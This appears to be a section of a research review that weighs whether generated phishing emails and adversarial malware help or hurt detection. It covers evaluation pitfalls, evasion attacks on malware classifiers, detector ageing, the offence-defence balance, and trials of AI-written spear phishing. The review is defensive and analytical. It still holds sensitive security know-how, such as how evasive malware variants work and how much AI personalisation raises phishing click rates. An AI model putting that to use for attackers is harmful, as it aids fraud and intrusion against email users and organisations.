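Instructions to the generator can create shortcuts even when a single model writes everything. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. The phishing emails contained real malicious links, which made them more realistic than most. But the instructions for the legitimate emails ruled out urgent language and requests to verify something or enter a password. Real companies send all of these, for example when a customer resets a password. An agent that treated every such request as phishing would do well on this test but badly in a real inbox. Al-Ajlan and colleagues found this kind of mistake in their own results, where the legitimate emails wrongly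 flagged often had urgent or persuasive wording.

Generated senders and links can also reveal a message's label. Toth and colleagues built their test set from 3,300 real emails by having a model write six variants of each, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more accurate of the two models they tested, wrongly labelled 398 valid emails as phishing when given only the subject and text. When it also had the sender, links and attachment names, the number fell to 215.

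Such details should also help a real filter. But where the researchers had to fill in missing details, they allowed only deceptive or invented web domains for phishing, and real company domains for legitimate mail as well. The improvement may therefore partly reflect this rule, which criminals do not always follow, since they sometimes send phishing from a hijacked account at a real company.

A filter trained on email from one model may learn patterns specific to that model and fail on email from another. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues call for researchers to test defences against several generators and several ways of directing them.

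### Duplicates and paraphrases

Duplicates can inflate a score even when a filter has learned no shortcut, because it can correctly classify a test email that it memorised in training. Public collections overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues gathered about 70,000 phishing emails and had 13,800 left after removing duplicates, close matches, and emails that were too short or too long. Eskandarian and colleagues removed about 10,000 of 25,000 emails as duplicates or near-duplicates.

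If a real email is in the training data and a model's paraphrase of it is in the test data, the overlap is harder to detect than an exact copy, because the wording differs even though the story may be the same. Eskandarian and colleagues generated variants of their real emails and then split the mixture at random, and they do not describe any step to keep an email and its variants on the same side of the split. Some of the high scores on the mixture could therefore come from filters matching stories that were also in their training data.

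A simple remedy is to give each original email and its variants the same number and put the whole family in either training or testing. Toth and colleagues recorded which original each variant came from and used this to check whether a model labelled the whole family correctly. Given the text alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all seven versions correctly for only 61% of the originals, mainly because it had trouble with spam.

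### False alarms at realistic volumes

Few of these studies show whether a retrained filter would be fit for an email provider to use. The filter that Al-Ajlan and colleagues trained on original emails wrongly flagged 305 of the legitimate emails in the test, or roughly 5%. A provider that flagged 5% of legitimate mail would soon lose its users. An improvement in such a filter may not carry over to one that must keep its false-positive rate near 0.1%.

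The compact filter that Eskandarian and colleagues propose for real-time use does better. Its published results on mixed email imply a false-positive rate of about 1.6% and a recall of 95%. But nearly half of the emails in their test were phishing. If only 1% of incoming mail were phishing, almost two-thirds of the emails the filter flagged would be legitimate. It might still be useful as one signal among several, or for choosing which emails a slower model should examine.

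Small tests can't measure low false-alarm rates. Afane and colleagues used 600 legitimate emails in their larger test of commercial filters, so a single false alarm amounts to 0.17%. To tell whether generated training data had raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a researcher would need tens of thousands of legitimate emails. Generating them would not solve the problem, because the false alarms that matter are those on mail that real people receive.

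### Altered spellings in Gmail

Google has reported results from a deployed filter, although the training did not involve new attacks. Spammers often disguise words by misspelling them or replacing letters with similar-looking characters. *Improving Text Classification Resilience and Efficiency with RETVec* (2023) describes a program that turns words into numbers for a filter to process. Google trained it on words with altered spellings so that a word and its disguised forms would receive similar numbers.

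When Google replaced the equivalent part of Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec, the spam detection rate rose by 38% and the false-positive rate fell by 19.4%. This is much stronger evidence than a higher F1 score on a balanced test, because both rates improved on real mail. But these are relative changes, and Google did not give the starting rates. A detection rate that rose by 38% must have started below about 73%, so the figure presumably describes one classifier and not all of Gmail's defences. RETVec also differed from the old component in its design, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from the altered spellings.

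RETVec matters here because an altered spelling of an ordinary word is harmless until someone uses it in a message to deceive. The Phishing Evolution Network sought some of the same protection by generating phishing emails, which is riskier. Chen and colleagues tested their filters against emails with small changes to the letters. Retraining on generated phishing reduced the share of these emails that fooled one filter from 67% to 41%, and the share that fooled RoBERTa from 15% to 9%. A defender worried mainly about disguised words could try altering the spelling in existing emails before generating new phishing.

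Training a filter on altered spellings can't prepare it for a new pretext, such as a fake invoice that asks the victim to telephone. Training it on generated emails might, and a large provider could test this with mail it already has. It could train one copy of a filter on real mail up to a certain date, a second on the same mail plus generated phishing, and a third on the same mail plus an equal amount of other real phishing. It would then set all three to the same low false-positive rate and compare how much real phishing each one caught from the next few months.

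## Whether generated malware improves malware detectors

Malware researchers have come closer than phishing researchers to comparing generated attacks with fresh real ones. They have also tested whether a detector can learn from examples that could not harm anyone. Most malware detectors convert a file into a list of numbers and classify the list, so a defender can generate new lists without writing any malware. If these lists train a detector as well as working files do, defenders have little reason to generate working malware for training.

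### Lists of numbers and working files

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible files the problem space and the set of possible lists the feature space. A function φ (phi) turns a file z into its list of numbers x:

φ(z) = x

Problem-space malware examples are files that still work and can do harm, whereas feature-space examples are lists of feature values, which nobody can run.

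Computing a file's list of feature values is easy, but finding a file that matches a given list is usually hard and may be impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic records the number of connections, the average number of bytes in each, and the total number of bytes. No real traffic could have 10 connections, an average of 100 bytes and a total of 5,000 bytes, because the total would have to be 1,000. Programs have similar constraints, and adding real code to change one number usually changes others too.

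Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic altered file. An attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, and the program must still do what it did before. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any routine clean-up before the detector analyses the file. The researchers built a system that meets these conditions and used it to generate thousands of altered Android apps, each in a few minutes. The apps evaded a well-known detector and a version of it that other researchers had designed to resist such attacks.

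A made-up list of numbers describing an app has none of these dangers, but its label may be wrong. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a test that replaced some of an app's numbers with numbers from other apps. The more numbers it replaced, the more often a detector that had classified the original correctly changed its classification. Some of the new lists may no longer have described malware, and a detector trained on them with the label "malware" would learn to flag harmless programs.

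### A direct comparison on three tasks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, could protect a model against realistic attacks. The tasks were classifying short texts, detecting botnet traffic and detecting Windows malware. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack against both copies and the original model.

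"Realistic" meant something different for each task. For text, the realistic examples had words replaced with synonyms, while the unrealistic ones had odd misspellings. For botnets, both kinds were lists of numbers, but the realistic lists followed the rules of network traffic. For malware, only the realistic examples were working files, and the researchers ran each one on an isolated system to check that it still functioned.

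The table gives the share of altered items that each model still labelled correctly. For malware, it shows the best result from the three kinds of unrealistic example the researchers tried.

| Task | Original model | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
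| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. One of the three kinds of unrealistic malware example followed every rule the researchers had set for a Windows program's numerical features, but it worked no better than the other two. Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help either.

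The realistic malware examples took far longer to generate. The fastest feature-space method took about 0.002 seconds per example, while each working file took about 45 seconds. At those speeds, generating 1,500 feature-space examples takes three seconds, and generating as many working files takes about 19 hours.

To explain the differences between tasks, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the direction in which each method moved an item through the feature space. On their scale, 1 means the realistic and unrealistic methods moved it in the same direction and 0 means the directions were unrelated. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. They also measured how far each method moved the item relative to its distance from the nearest item of the class the attacker wanted to imitate. By this measure, the working malware files moved about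 2,000 times as far as the made-up lists.

This difference in distance makes the malware result harder to interpret. The lists may have failed because their changes were so small and went in the wrong direction, rather than because they couldn't be turned into files. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest developing feature-space methods that imitate the direction and size of realistic changes. A defender would need realistic examples to imitate, but these could come from past attacks.

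The comparison also favoured the working files in two ways. The researchers tested the detectors only against the attack that had produced the working training files. They also aimed the fastest kind of list at a neural network, while the detector they were trying to protect was of a different type.

The botnet scores in the table count only malicious traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also get 100%. Training on unrealistic lists barely reduced the models' ability to rank malicious traffic above harmless traffic, which is reassuring, but the researchers do not give false-positive rates at the cut-off they used.

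### What detectors gained from working malware

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues measured how much protection a detector gets from training on altered malware that still works, and what the drawbacks are. They used MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and three published attacks that alter malware without breaking it (Disp, IPR and Kreuk). They set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless files. This kept a detector from looking better just by flagging more files.

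In the best results, training MalConv on an attack reduced that same attack's success rate from 90% to 5% for Disp, from 26% to 6% for IPR, and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk. The table shows how two kinds of training affected all three attacks and the detector's recall on ordinary malware. The middle row averages the results for several detectors.

| Altered malware in the training data | Disp succeeds | IPR succeeds | Kreuk succeeds | Recall on ordinary malware |
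|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Disp only | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on all three attacks protected the detector well against each, but raised the share of ordinary malware it missed from 3.9% to 8.8%. In the worst case, training on stronger versions of the Kreuk attack cut recall to 17%, and the attack then succeeded more often than before. For a company that rarely meets such attacks, the extra missed malware could easily outweigh the added protection.

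Training on one attack gave uneven protection against the others. Training on Disp helped against IPR and somewhat against Kreuk, but training on IPR did little against the other two. Lucas and colleagues also tested the detector trained on all three attacks against a different set of alterations, published by another group. It caught 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original detector.

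These success rates come from attacks on the same 100 malicious files. If those files are a fair sample, a measured rate of 5% could reflect a true rate between about 2% and 11%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the large reductions, but it could explain small differences between training methods.

This kind of training had previously required too much computation to be practical. At the speed of the original IPR attack, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years on a single machine. Lucas and colleagues made the attacks faster, stopped each one early and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days.

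Training on randomly altered malware helped much less. Disp still succeeded 78% of the time against a detector trained this way, compared with 13% when the alterations had targeted the detector's weaknesses. The most useful training files therefore resemble the ones an attacker would want, though they don't have to be the best an attacker could make. Training on files from a Disp attack stopped after one pass through each file cut the attack's success rate to 30%, and using files from ten passes cut it to 9%. The researchers trained on every resulting file, whether or not it had evaded the detector.

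### Training on files that do not run

Lucas and colleagues also trained MalConv on files they had altered without trying to keep them working. This cut the success of Disp, IPR and Kreuk by 26%, 16% and 36% respectively, even though the training data included none of those attacks. Recall on ordinary malware fell to 86%, a larger drop than training on any one of the three attacks in its mild form caused.

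In the follow-up study *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) again trained detectors without making working malware, but improved the method enough to reverse the earlier comparison. The new detectors were on average 54% more robust to attack and 7% more accurate on ordinary files than those in earlier work, and training them took 91% less computation. This is strong evidence that defenders do not need to generate working malware to train detectors that read raw bytes.

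The result seems to conflict with the failure of unrealistic examples in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware test, but the two experiments used different kinds of detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector used about 24,000 calculated features, many of which depend on one another, so a made-up example can combine feature values that no real file could have. A detector like MalConv takes the bytes themselves as input, and made-up examples can't be impossible in this way because any sequence of bytes is a file, even if it doesn't run.

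Working malware is still useful for testing, because a defender who wants to know whether an attack would succeed has to try one that a criminal could actually use. The 2024 study reduces this need with quick measurements that predict which detectors are likely to be the most robust. The researchers then ran the real attacks on only the most promising detectors. This identified the best detector in a group and took about 20 to 50% of the computation that testing them all would have required.

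### Training on numbers alone

The most recent test of made-up lists concerns new attack campaigns, for which defenders have only a few real files. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, complains that researchers who generate malware usually measure whether it evades detectors and seldom check whether it improves them. Rullo's own method adds made-up lists of 128 numbers, the form in which a newer version of MalConv represents a file just before it decides. Each list comes from a simple formula:

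m̃ = g + αΔ

Here g is the list for a real harmless file, and Δ (delta) is the direction from harmless files towards the few known files of a malware family. It gives more weight to the numbers that best separate the two groups. The method picks α (alpha) at random between 0.1 and 1, so some new lists stay close to the harmless file and others move further towards the malware. The detector trains on every new list m̃ as an example of malware.

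Rullo simulated a new campaign for each of 57 malware families. The detector trained on only five files from that family, along with tens of thousands from other families, and was then tested on the family's ten newest files. Without made-up lists, it caught 510 of the 570 test files, or 89%. After retraining with 50 made-up lists for each family it had detected poorly, it caught 558, or 98%.

The retrained detectors caught more malware, but they also wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of harmless files, compared with less than 1% for the original detector. Lowering the original detector's cut-off would also have caught more malware, and Rullo does not compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. In nine of the 23 families tested, lists that pointed towards an unrelated malware family worked at least as well as lists that pointed towards the right one. This adds to the suspicion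 that some of the gain came simply from flagging more files.

Rullo also retrained detectors on malware files altered by 11 published attack methods. These detectors performed about as well as those trained on made-up lists for most malware families and worse for five. They had the same problem with false alarms, which exceeded 10% for three families. Generating the altered files took 655 minutes per family, against about six minutes for the lists. Rullo did not check whether the altered files still worked, so made-up lists may not train detectors as well as working malware would.

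The detectors trained on made-up lists also caught 1,886 of 1,961 altered files that Rullo had designed to evade the original MalConv. An attacker who targeted the retrained detectors would probably get more files past them.

Some researchers would avoid generated examples altogether. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes choosing features whose values an attacker's changes can only raise, and using a detector whose malware score never falls when a value rises. Such changes then cannot make malware look harmless, and the designers can prove this without generating any attacks. As with adversarial training, the guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the designers anticipated.

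### Scripts rewritten by a language model

None of these experiments used a language model to write the malware. The best-known result with a language model comes from a security vendor's December 2024 report, Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. The company took real malicious scripts from 2021 and earlier, found on phishing pages, and had a language model produce 10,000 rewritten versions. Adding these to its detector's training data raised the detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later by 10%.

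This retrospective test used real attacks, which makes it more relevant than most of the experiments on generated phishing. It suggests that rewriting old malware can prepare a detector for some of the changes that criminals make later. The company put a detector retrained this way into one of its products.

The report omits much of what a reader needs to judge the gain. Unit 42 does not give the starting detection rate or say whether 10% means ten percentage points or a tenth more than before. It gives no false-positive rate for either version. It also does not report what would have happened if the company had added 10,000 real scripts instead, or had made simpler changes to the old scripts without a language model. Unit 42 also sells the product that uses the detector.

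The rewritten scripts still behaved like the originals, so they were harmful. Language models may be able to help without producing anything harmful. Rullo cites work in which a language model converted the instructions in real malware into lists of numbers, and a second program then generated variations of those lists.

There is little academic evidence on malware written by language models. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2026) reports adding generated malware data to a classifier's training set, but leaves large language models to future work. It kept all the generated samples and suggests that filtering out the poor ones would improve the results.

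### How detectors age

A malware detector that does very well in the laboratory can do badly a year later. Published F1 scores for Android malware detection had reached 0.99 when the first version of *TESSERACT*, from 2018, questioned whether the problem was solved. The researchers attributed these high scores to unrealistic shares of malware and to training data newer than the test apps.

*LAMDA* (2025) covers a longer period. Its researchers trained four standard types of detector on two years of Android apps, then tested them on apps from the same years, from 2016 and 2017, and from 2018 to 2025. All four did well on apps from the training years, but their performance fell sharply as the gap between training and test apps grew. Age alone doesn't determine how fast a detector declines, since the researchers found much smaller changes from year to year in an older collection of apps.

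Malware developers cause some of this decline deliberately. According to *Trident*, they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no product detects them. Other causes are unrelated to detectors, such as a new version of Android that changes how all apps are written.

Shuffling old and new files together is especially misleading in experiments with generated malware. If a file from next year is in the training set, its generated variants will be too, so the detector may train on dozens of variants of malware it should not have seen yet. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) calls any malware classification result questionable if the files have no dates.

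Few of the experiments on generated malware avoid this problem completely. Lucas and colleagues do not report dividing their files by date. Rullo tested each detector on the newest files of one family, but the detector's training data could include even newer files from other families. New techniques often spread between families, so these files may have made the test easier.

### Fresh samples compared with generated ones

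The most informative comparison comes from McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*. They trained a program to alter malicious Android apps so that detectors would miss them, then trained seven types of detector on the altered apps. They followed the detectors for three years, using a realistic mix in which about 10% of the apps were malicious. They also updated some detectors every month with 400 newly labelled real apps, chosen because the detector was unsure about them.

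The table gives each group's average F1 score on unaltered apps over the three years, and how often malware altered by the program evaded the detectors. In this test, the program had detailed information about the detectors but did not change its strategy over time.

| Training | F1 score on real apps | Altered malware that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data only | 0.267 | 99.9% |
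| Generated variants added once | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Fresh real apps every month | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Generated variants once, then fresh real apps | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Fresh real apps and new variants together | 0.490 | 0.6% |

Training on fresh samples of real malware raised the detectors' F1 score on malware that criminals had released by 0.231, about eight times the gain from training on generated variants. But the fresh samples gave almost no protection against an attacker who altered malware specifically to evade the detector, while the generated variants did protect against this. The detectors needed both kinds of example to do well on both measures.

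Training detectors on the alterations that McFadden and colleagues simulated improved their performance on real apps only slightly. If many criminals had been altering their apps in this way, the gain should have been much larger. Either few criminals did so during those years, or they used different methods. A defender would need to know how common these attacks are before deciding how much accuracy to give up for protection against them.

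In the first month, detectors trained on generated variants had a lower average F1 score (0.748) than those trained without them (0.804). The variants helped only later, as real malware became less like the original training data. Over the full three years, three of the seven detector types scored lower with the variants than without them.

The protection also depended on knowing what attackers could do. With full access to the hardened detectors, the program found new ways past them 9.9% of the time. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors using only half of the changes the program could make. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the changes succeeded 91.3% of the time. A defender would therefore have to keep generating new variants as attackers found new methods.

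Within a given set of changes, the variety of the variants made a large difference. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors on variants from an older attack method that picks the change that looks best at each step. Their own program still evaded those detectors 62.4% of the time, apparently because the older method had explored too few combinations. Rullo's results also suggest that variety matters, since 500 made-up lists per family worked no better than 50.

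Defenders may not need to build an altered app for every variant. McFadden and colleagues knew how each permitted change would affect a detector's numbers, so their program could represent an app as a list of those numbers while it searched. A list produced this way corresponds to changes that someone could really make, unlike most of the lists that failed in the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Publishing the list with a record of the changes could still do harm, because an attacker could apply them.

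Relying on fresh samples also has drawbacks. The three-year experiment used labels for 400 new apps a month, or 14,400 for each detector, on the assumption that correct labels would be ready in time for each monthly update. Joyce and colleagues, however, waited at least 90 days for antivirus verdicts to settle. Large security companies can pay analysts to label files sooner, but a small research group probably can't. Kan and colleagues followed retrained detectors over time and found that even regular retraining does not guarantee steady performance.

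Generated examples are most clearly useful when few real samples exist. In the first days of a campaign, a company may have five files from a new family and no way to get 400. Made-up lists could help during that period if the company can keep false alarms under control, and it could replace them with real files as those arrive. Generated examples might also help with evasive malware that every antivirus product missed at first, but none of the experiments described here tested a detector trained on generated malware against the EMBER2024 collection of such files.

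## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same generator

Training a detector on generated attacks can improve it and still leave its users worse off if attackers gain more from the same generator than the detector's developers do. Researchers call this comparison the offence-defence balance. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) trace the term to military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win.

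The balance can also be measured by the damage attackers do and the inconvenience defenders put up with, such as having to remember thirty passwords (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). A filter's false alarms are one such inconvenience, so a filter that stops more phishing but also blocks more genuine invoices has not clearly shifted the balance towards defence. Lohn doubts that a single definition of the balance is possible and prefers to ask which way AI will move it from where it is now.

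### What a generator adds to existing attacks

Criminals sent phishing emails and wrote malware long before language models existed, so the total harm from these attacks is a poor measure of the harm a generator causes. A better measure is marginal risk, the extra risk a new tool brings compared with what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models.

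*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a way to assess the risk a new model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then presents evidence of additional risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found too little research to say how much risk open-weight models added.

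How much a phishing generator helps attackers depends heavily on what they are assumed to have already. It adds everything AI has contributed to phishing if they would otherwise write every email by hand, but a generator built by defenders may add almost nothing if they already have an equally good open-weight model. Pajola and colleagues had attackers with such a model in mind when they judged the risk of releasing E-PhishGen to be minimal.

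Published examples can add some risk even if the generator stays private. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found that small open-weight models often had difficulty writing well-structured phishing emails. They improved one by training it on invented people and matching emails that GPT-4o had written. Synthetic phishing can therefore train a generator as well as a filter. The researchers withheld their code because they were worried about misuse.

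### How the balance changes as both sides invest

A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally can still shift the advantage to one side. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, when the two sides increase their investment, the attacker benefits if investment is low and the defender benefits if it is high.

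A cyberattacker needs a flaw that the defender has not already fixed. If neither side has searched much, they have probably found different flaws, so the attacker can use whatever it has found. If both have searched thoroughly, the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them, independently of the other side. The attacker can use a flaw with probability p(1 − p), which is the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender does not. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is then:

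1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]¹⁰

This comes to about 9% when p is 1%, 94% when p is 50%, and 9% again when p is 99%. An AI model that raised p from 1% to 50% for both sides would therefore be very bad for the defender, but raising it from 50% to 99% for both would be very good.

The later, safer stage exists because a program has a limited number of flaws and a repair removes one for good. Phishing has no comparable limit, because criminals can keep inventing pretexts, and a filter that has learned to recognise fake invoices does not make anyone immune to them. Malware is also hard to exhaust, because attackers can disguise the same program in so many ways. More investment may still help filters and malware detectors, but this argument does not guarantee that defenders will eventually gain the advantage.

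Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. Several of these arguments apply to filters. An attacker needs only one success and can choose whom to strike, while defenders have to be reliable and have more bureaucracy to get through. But defenders also design the systems that attackers must get into, can watch their own networks, and can put several defences in an attacker's way.

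With a generator, each failed attempt wastes less effort, which matters most to attackers because they need only one success. But AI can also help defenders watch their networks, and Lohn expects it to help them design systems with fewer weaknesses.

### A worked example

For phishing, the number of victims depends on how many emails attackers send, how many pass the filter, and how many of the delivered emails succeed:

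victims = emails sent × (1 − recall) × success rate

The figures in the table are invented. Attackers send 10,000 emails in each case.

| | Filter's recall | Emails delivered | Success rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers use a generator | 95% | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Attackers use a generator | 90% | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Developers retrain the filter | 96.7% | 333 | 3% | 10 |
| The retrained filter is slightly better | 97% | 300 | 3% | 9 |
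| Only half the inboxes get that better filter | 97% or 90% | 650 | 3% | 19.5 |

Returning to the old recall of 95% would still leave 15 victims, because the generated emails fool more of the people who read them. To cancel the attackers' gain, the filter has to let through a smaller share of phishing than before the generator existed, without raising more false alarms. If the generator also let attackers send twice as many emails, recall would have to reach 98.3%.

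The example can also show how much generated training data adds beyond what new real data would. Suppose that retraining on fresh real phishing alone would have raised recall from 90% to 95%, cutting the number of victims from 30 to 15, and that adding generated phishing raises recall to 97%, leaving nine victims. Retraining on both prevents 21 thefts, but only six of those are due to the generated emails.

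Defenders can also reduce the success rate. If they left the filter at 90% but cut the success rate from 3% to 1%, for instance with sign-in methods that make a stolen password useless, there would again be 10 victims. Czybik and colleagues consider such limits on the damage from a click more reliable than detection, and defenders can introduce them without generating phishing.

### Click rates in trials with people

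Several research groups have measured how often people click on AI-written phishing. These rates are higher than the success rate in the example would be, because someone who clicks may still not enter a password.

*Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, early 2024) reports a trial that sent emails to 112 people who had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing. Emails by GPT-4 did better than ordinary phishing but worse than emails that people had written using a set of rules for deceptive messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, with 101 people, in which an AI system researched each person online and wrote a personal email. These emails did as well as those written by human experts. A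 journal article from June 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same click rates from the same number of people, so it does not count as newer evidence.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 7,741 staff at a university, as part of its regular phishing training. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked in each trial.

| Trial | Ordinary or generic phishing | Written by AI | Written by human experts |
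|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 112 people | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | About 4% | 10.0% (personalised) | 24.2% (personalised) |

The tie in the second trial is weak evidence that AI had caught up with experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a different one for each person.

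Czybik and colleagues let the human writer personalise emails as well. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, and the resulting emails drew more than twice as many clicks as the AI-written ones. However, the AI emails came from small open-weight models that are now old. In a brief comparison, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the recipients, and the strongest models have improved greatly since. The staff also knew a phishing exercise was coming. An attacker using a current model would probably do better than 10%.

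The trial's headline result, that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, is probably too high for a different reason. The researchers could personalise emails only for staff who had information about themselves online, and these people also clicked more often on generic emails. Within this group, the published click rates average about 7% for the generic email written by AI and 5% for the one written by a person. Personalisation therefore multiplied this group's clicks by between 1.5 and 2, though the exact figure is uncertain because each generic email went to only about 300 of them.

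In this trial, the generic email written by AI drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients and the one written by a human from 4.1%, so the attacker gained nothing by having AI write a single message for everyone. The attacker did gain by using AI to personalise thousands of messages, which would have taken a person months.

The emails differed more in cost than in clicks. AI personalisation cost about three cents per email, or 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. The researcher's emails took about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. In their second study, Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when attackers target large groups.

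More personal information does not always produce a better email. In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, people with the most information online clicked on 6.3% of personalised emails, about half the rate of people with less. The researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose specific details. People with long profiles may also have been more careful, but they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails.

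In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues tested the effect of personal details by showing 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one. Each added level raised the odds of saying they would click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or did not suit the way their workplace communicated.

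The choice of pretext can matter as much as who writes the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing exercises, describes a field experiment with 7,225 students in which the average click rate was 13.3%. The rate was 37.3% for an email threatening their course registration, a larger relative increase than Czybik and colleagues found from AI personalisation in the like-for-like comparison.

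### How much generated phishing gets past filters

The trials provide much less evidence about the other rate in the worked example, the share of phishing that passes the filter. Czybik and colleagues report that a university's commercial security system flagged only one of 3,949 of their emails. At that rate, a filter would hardly reduce the number of victims.

But the links led to a harmless training page, so a system that checks where links go would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also give no separate figures for AI-written and human-written emails. The result shows this system could not recognise the text as phishing, but it may have done no better with similar emails written by people. The drop in Gmail's accuracy on GPT-4o's rewrites is better evidence of the effect AI adds, because Afane and colleagues also tested the originals.

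Defenders can use a language model to read suspicious emails instead of writing new ones. In the second study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, slightly more than the 96.7% needed in the worked example. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. The researchers still concluded that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. They based this largely on the falling cost of attacks, since they did not measure how many victims would remain if email providers used such a model.

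### How much attackers already use AI

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They found that by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim works with, often to obtain a payment.

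Nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote a particular email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) uses data going back to February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People almost certainly wrote those early emails, so the researchers could see how often their methods mistook human writing for AI writing, and adjust for it.

These figures show that attackers use generators, which weakens the case for keeping defenders from using similar ones. They do not show how many more people fall victim as a result. Barracuda had caught every email in the collection, so the study does not cover emails that slipped through, which matter most for the worked example.

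The content of the emails suggests a modest change. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao saying that attackers mainly use AI to correct and improve their writing, and have not changed their strategies. They also use it to produce several versions of the same message, which could help them evade filters that, like Botnet Judo, look for repeated text.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it very likely that AI has contributed to the recent increase in phishing and deepfakes. They think AI has mattered less than other causes in the theft of data and passwords and in the development of new attacks. They found strong evidence that criminals and governments use AI in cyberattacks, but could not say whether it had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. The number of recorded attacks may rise partly because defenders have become better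 at noticing them.

It is harder to find out which models attackers use. The case for free generation depends on criminals being able to get what they need from open-weight models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that some of these attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to models.

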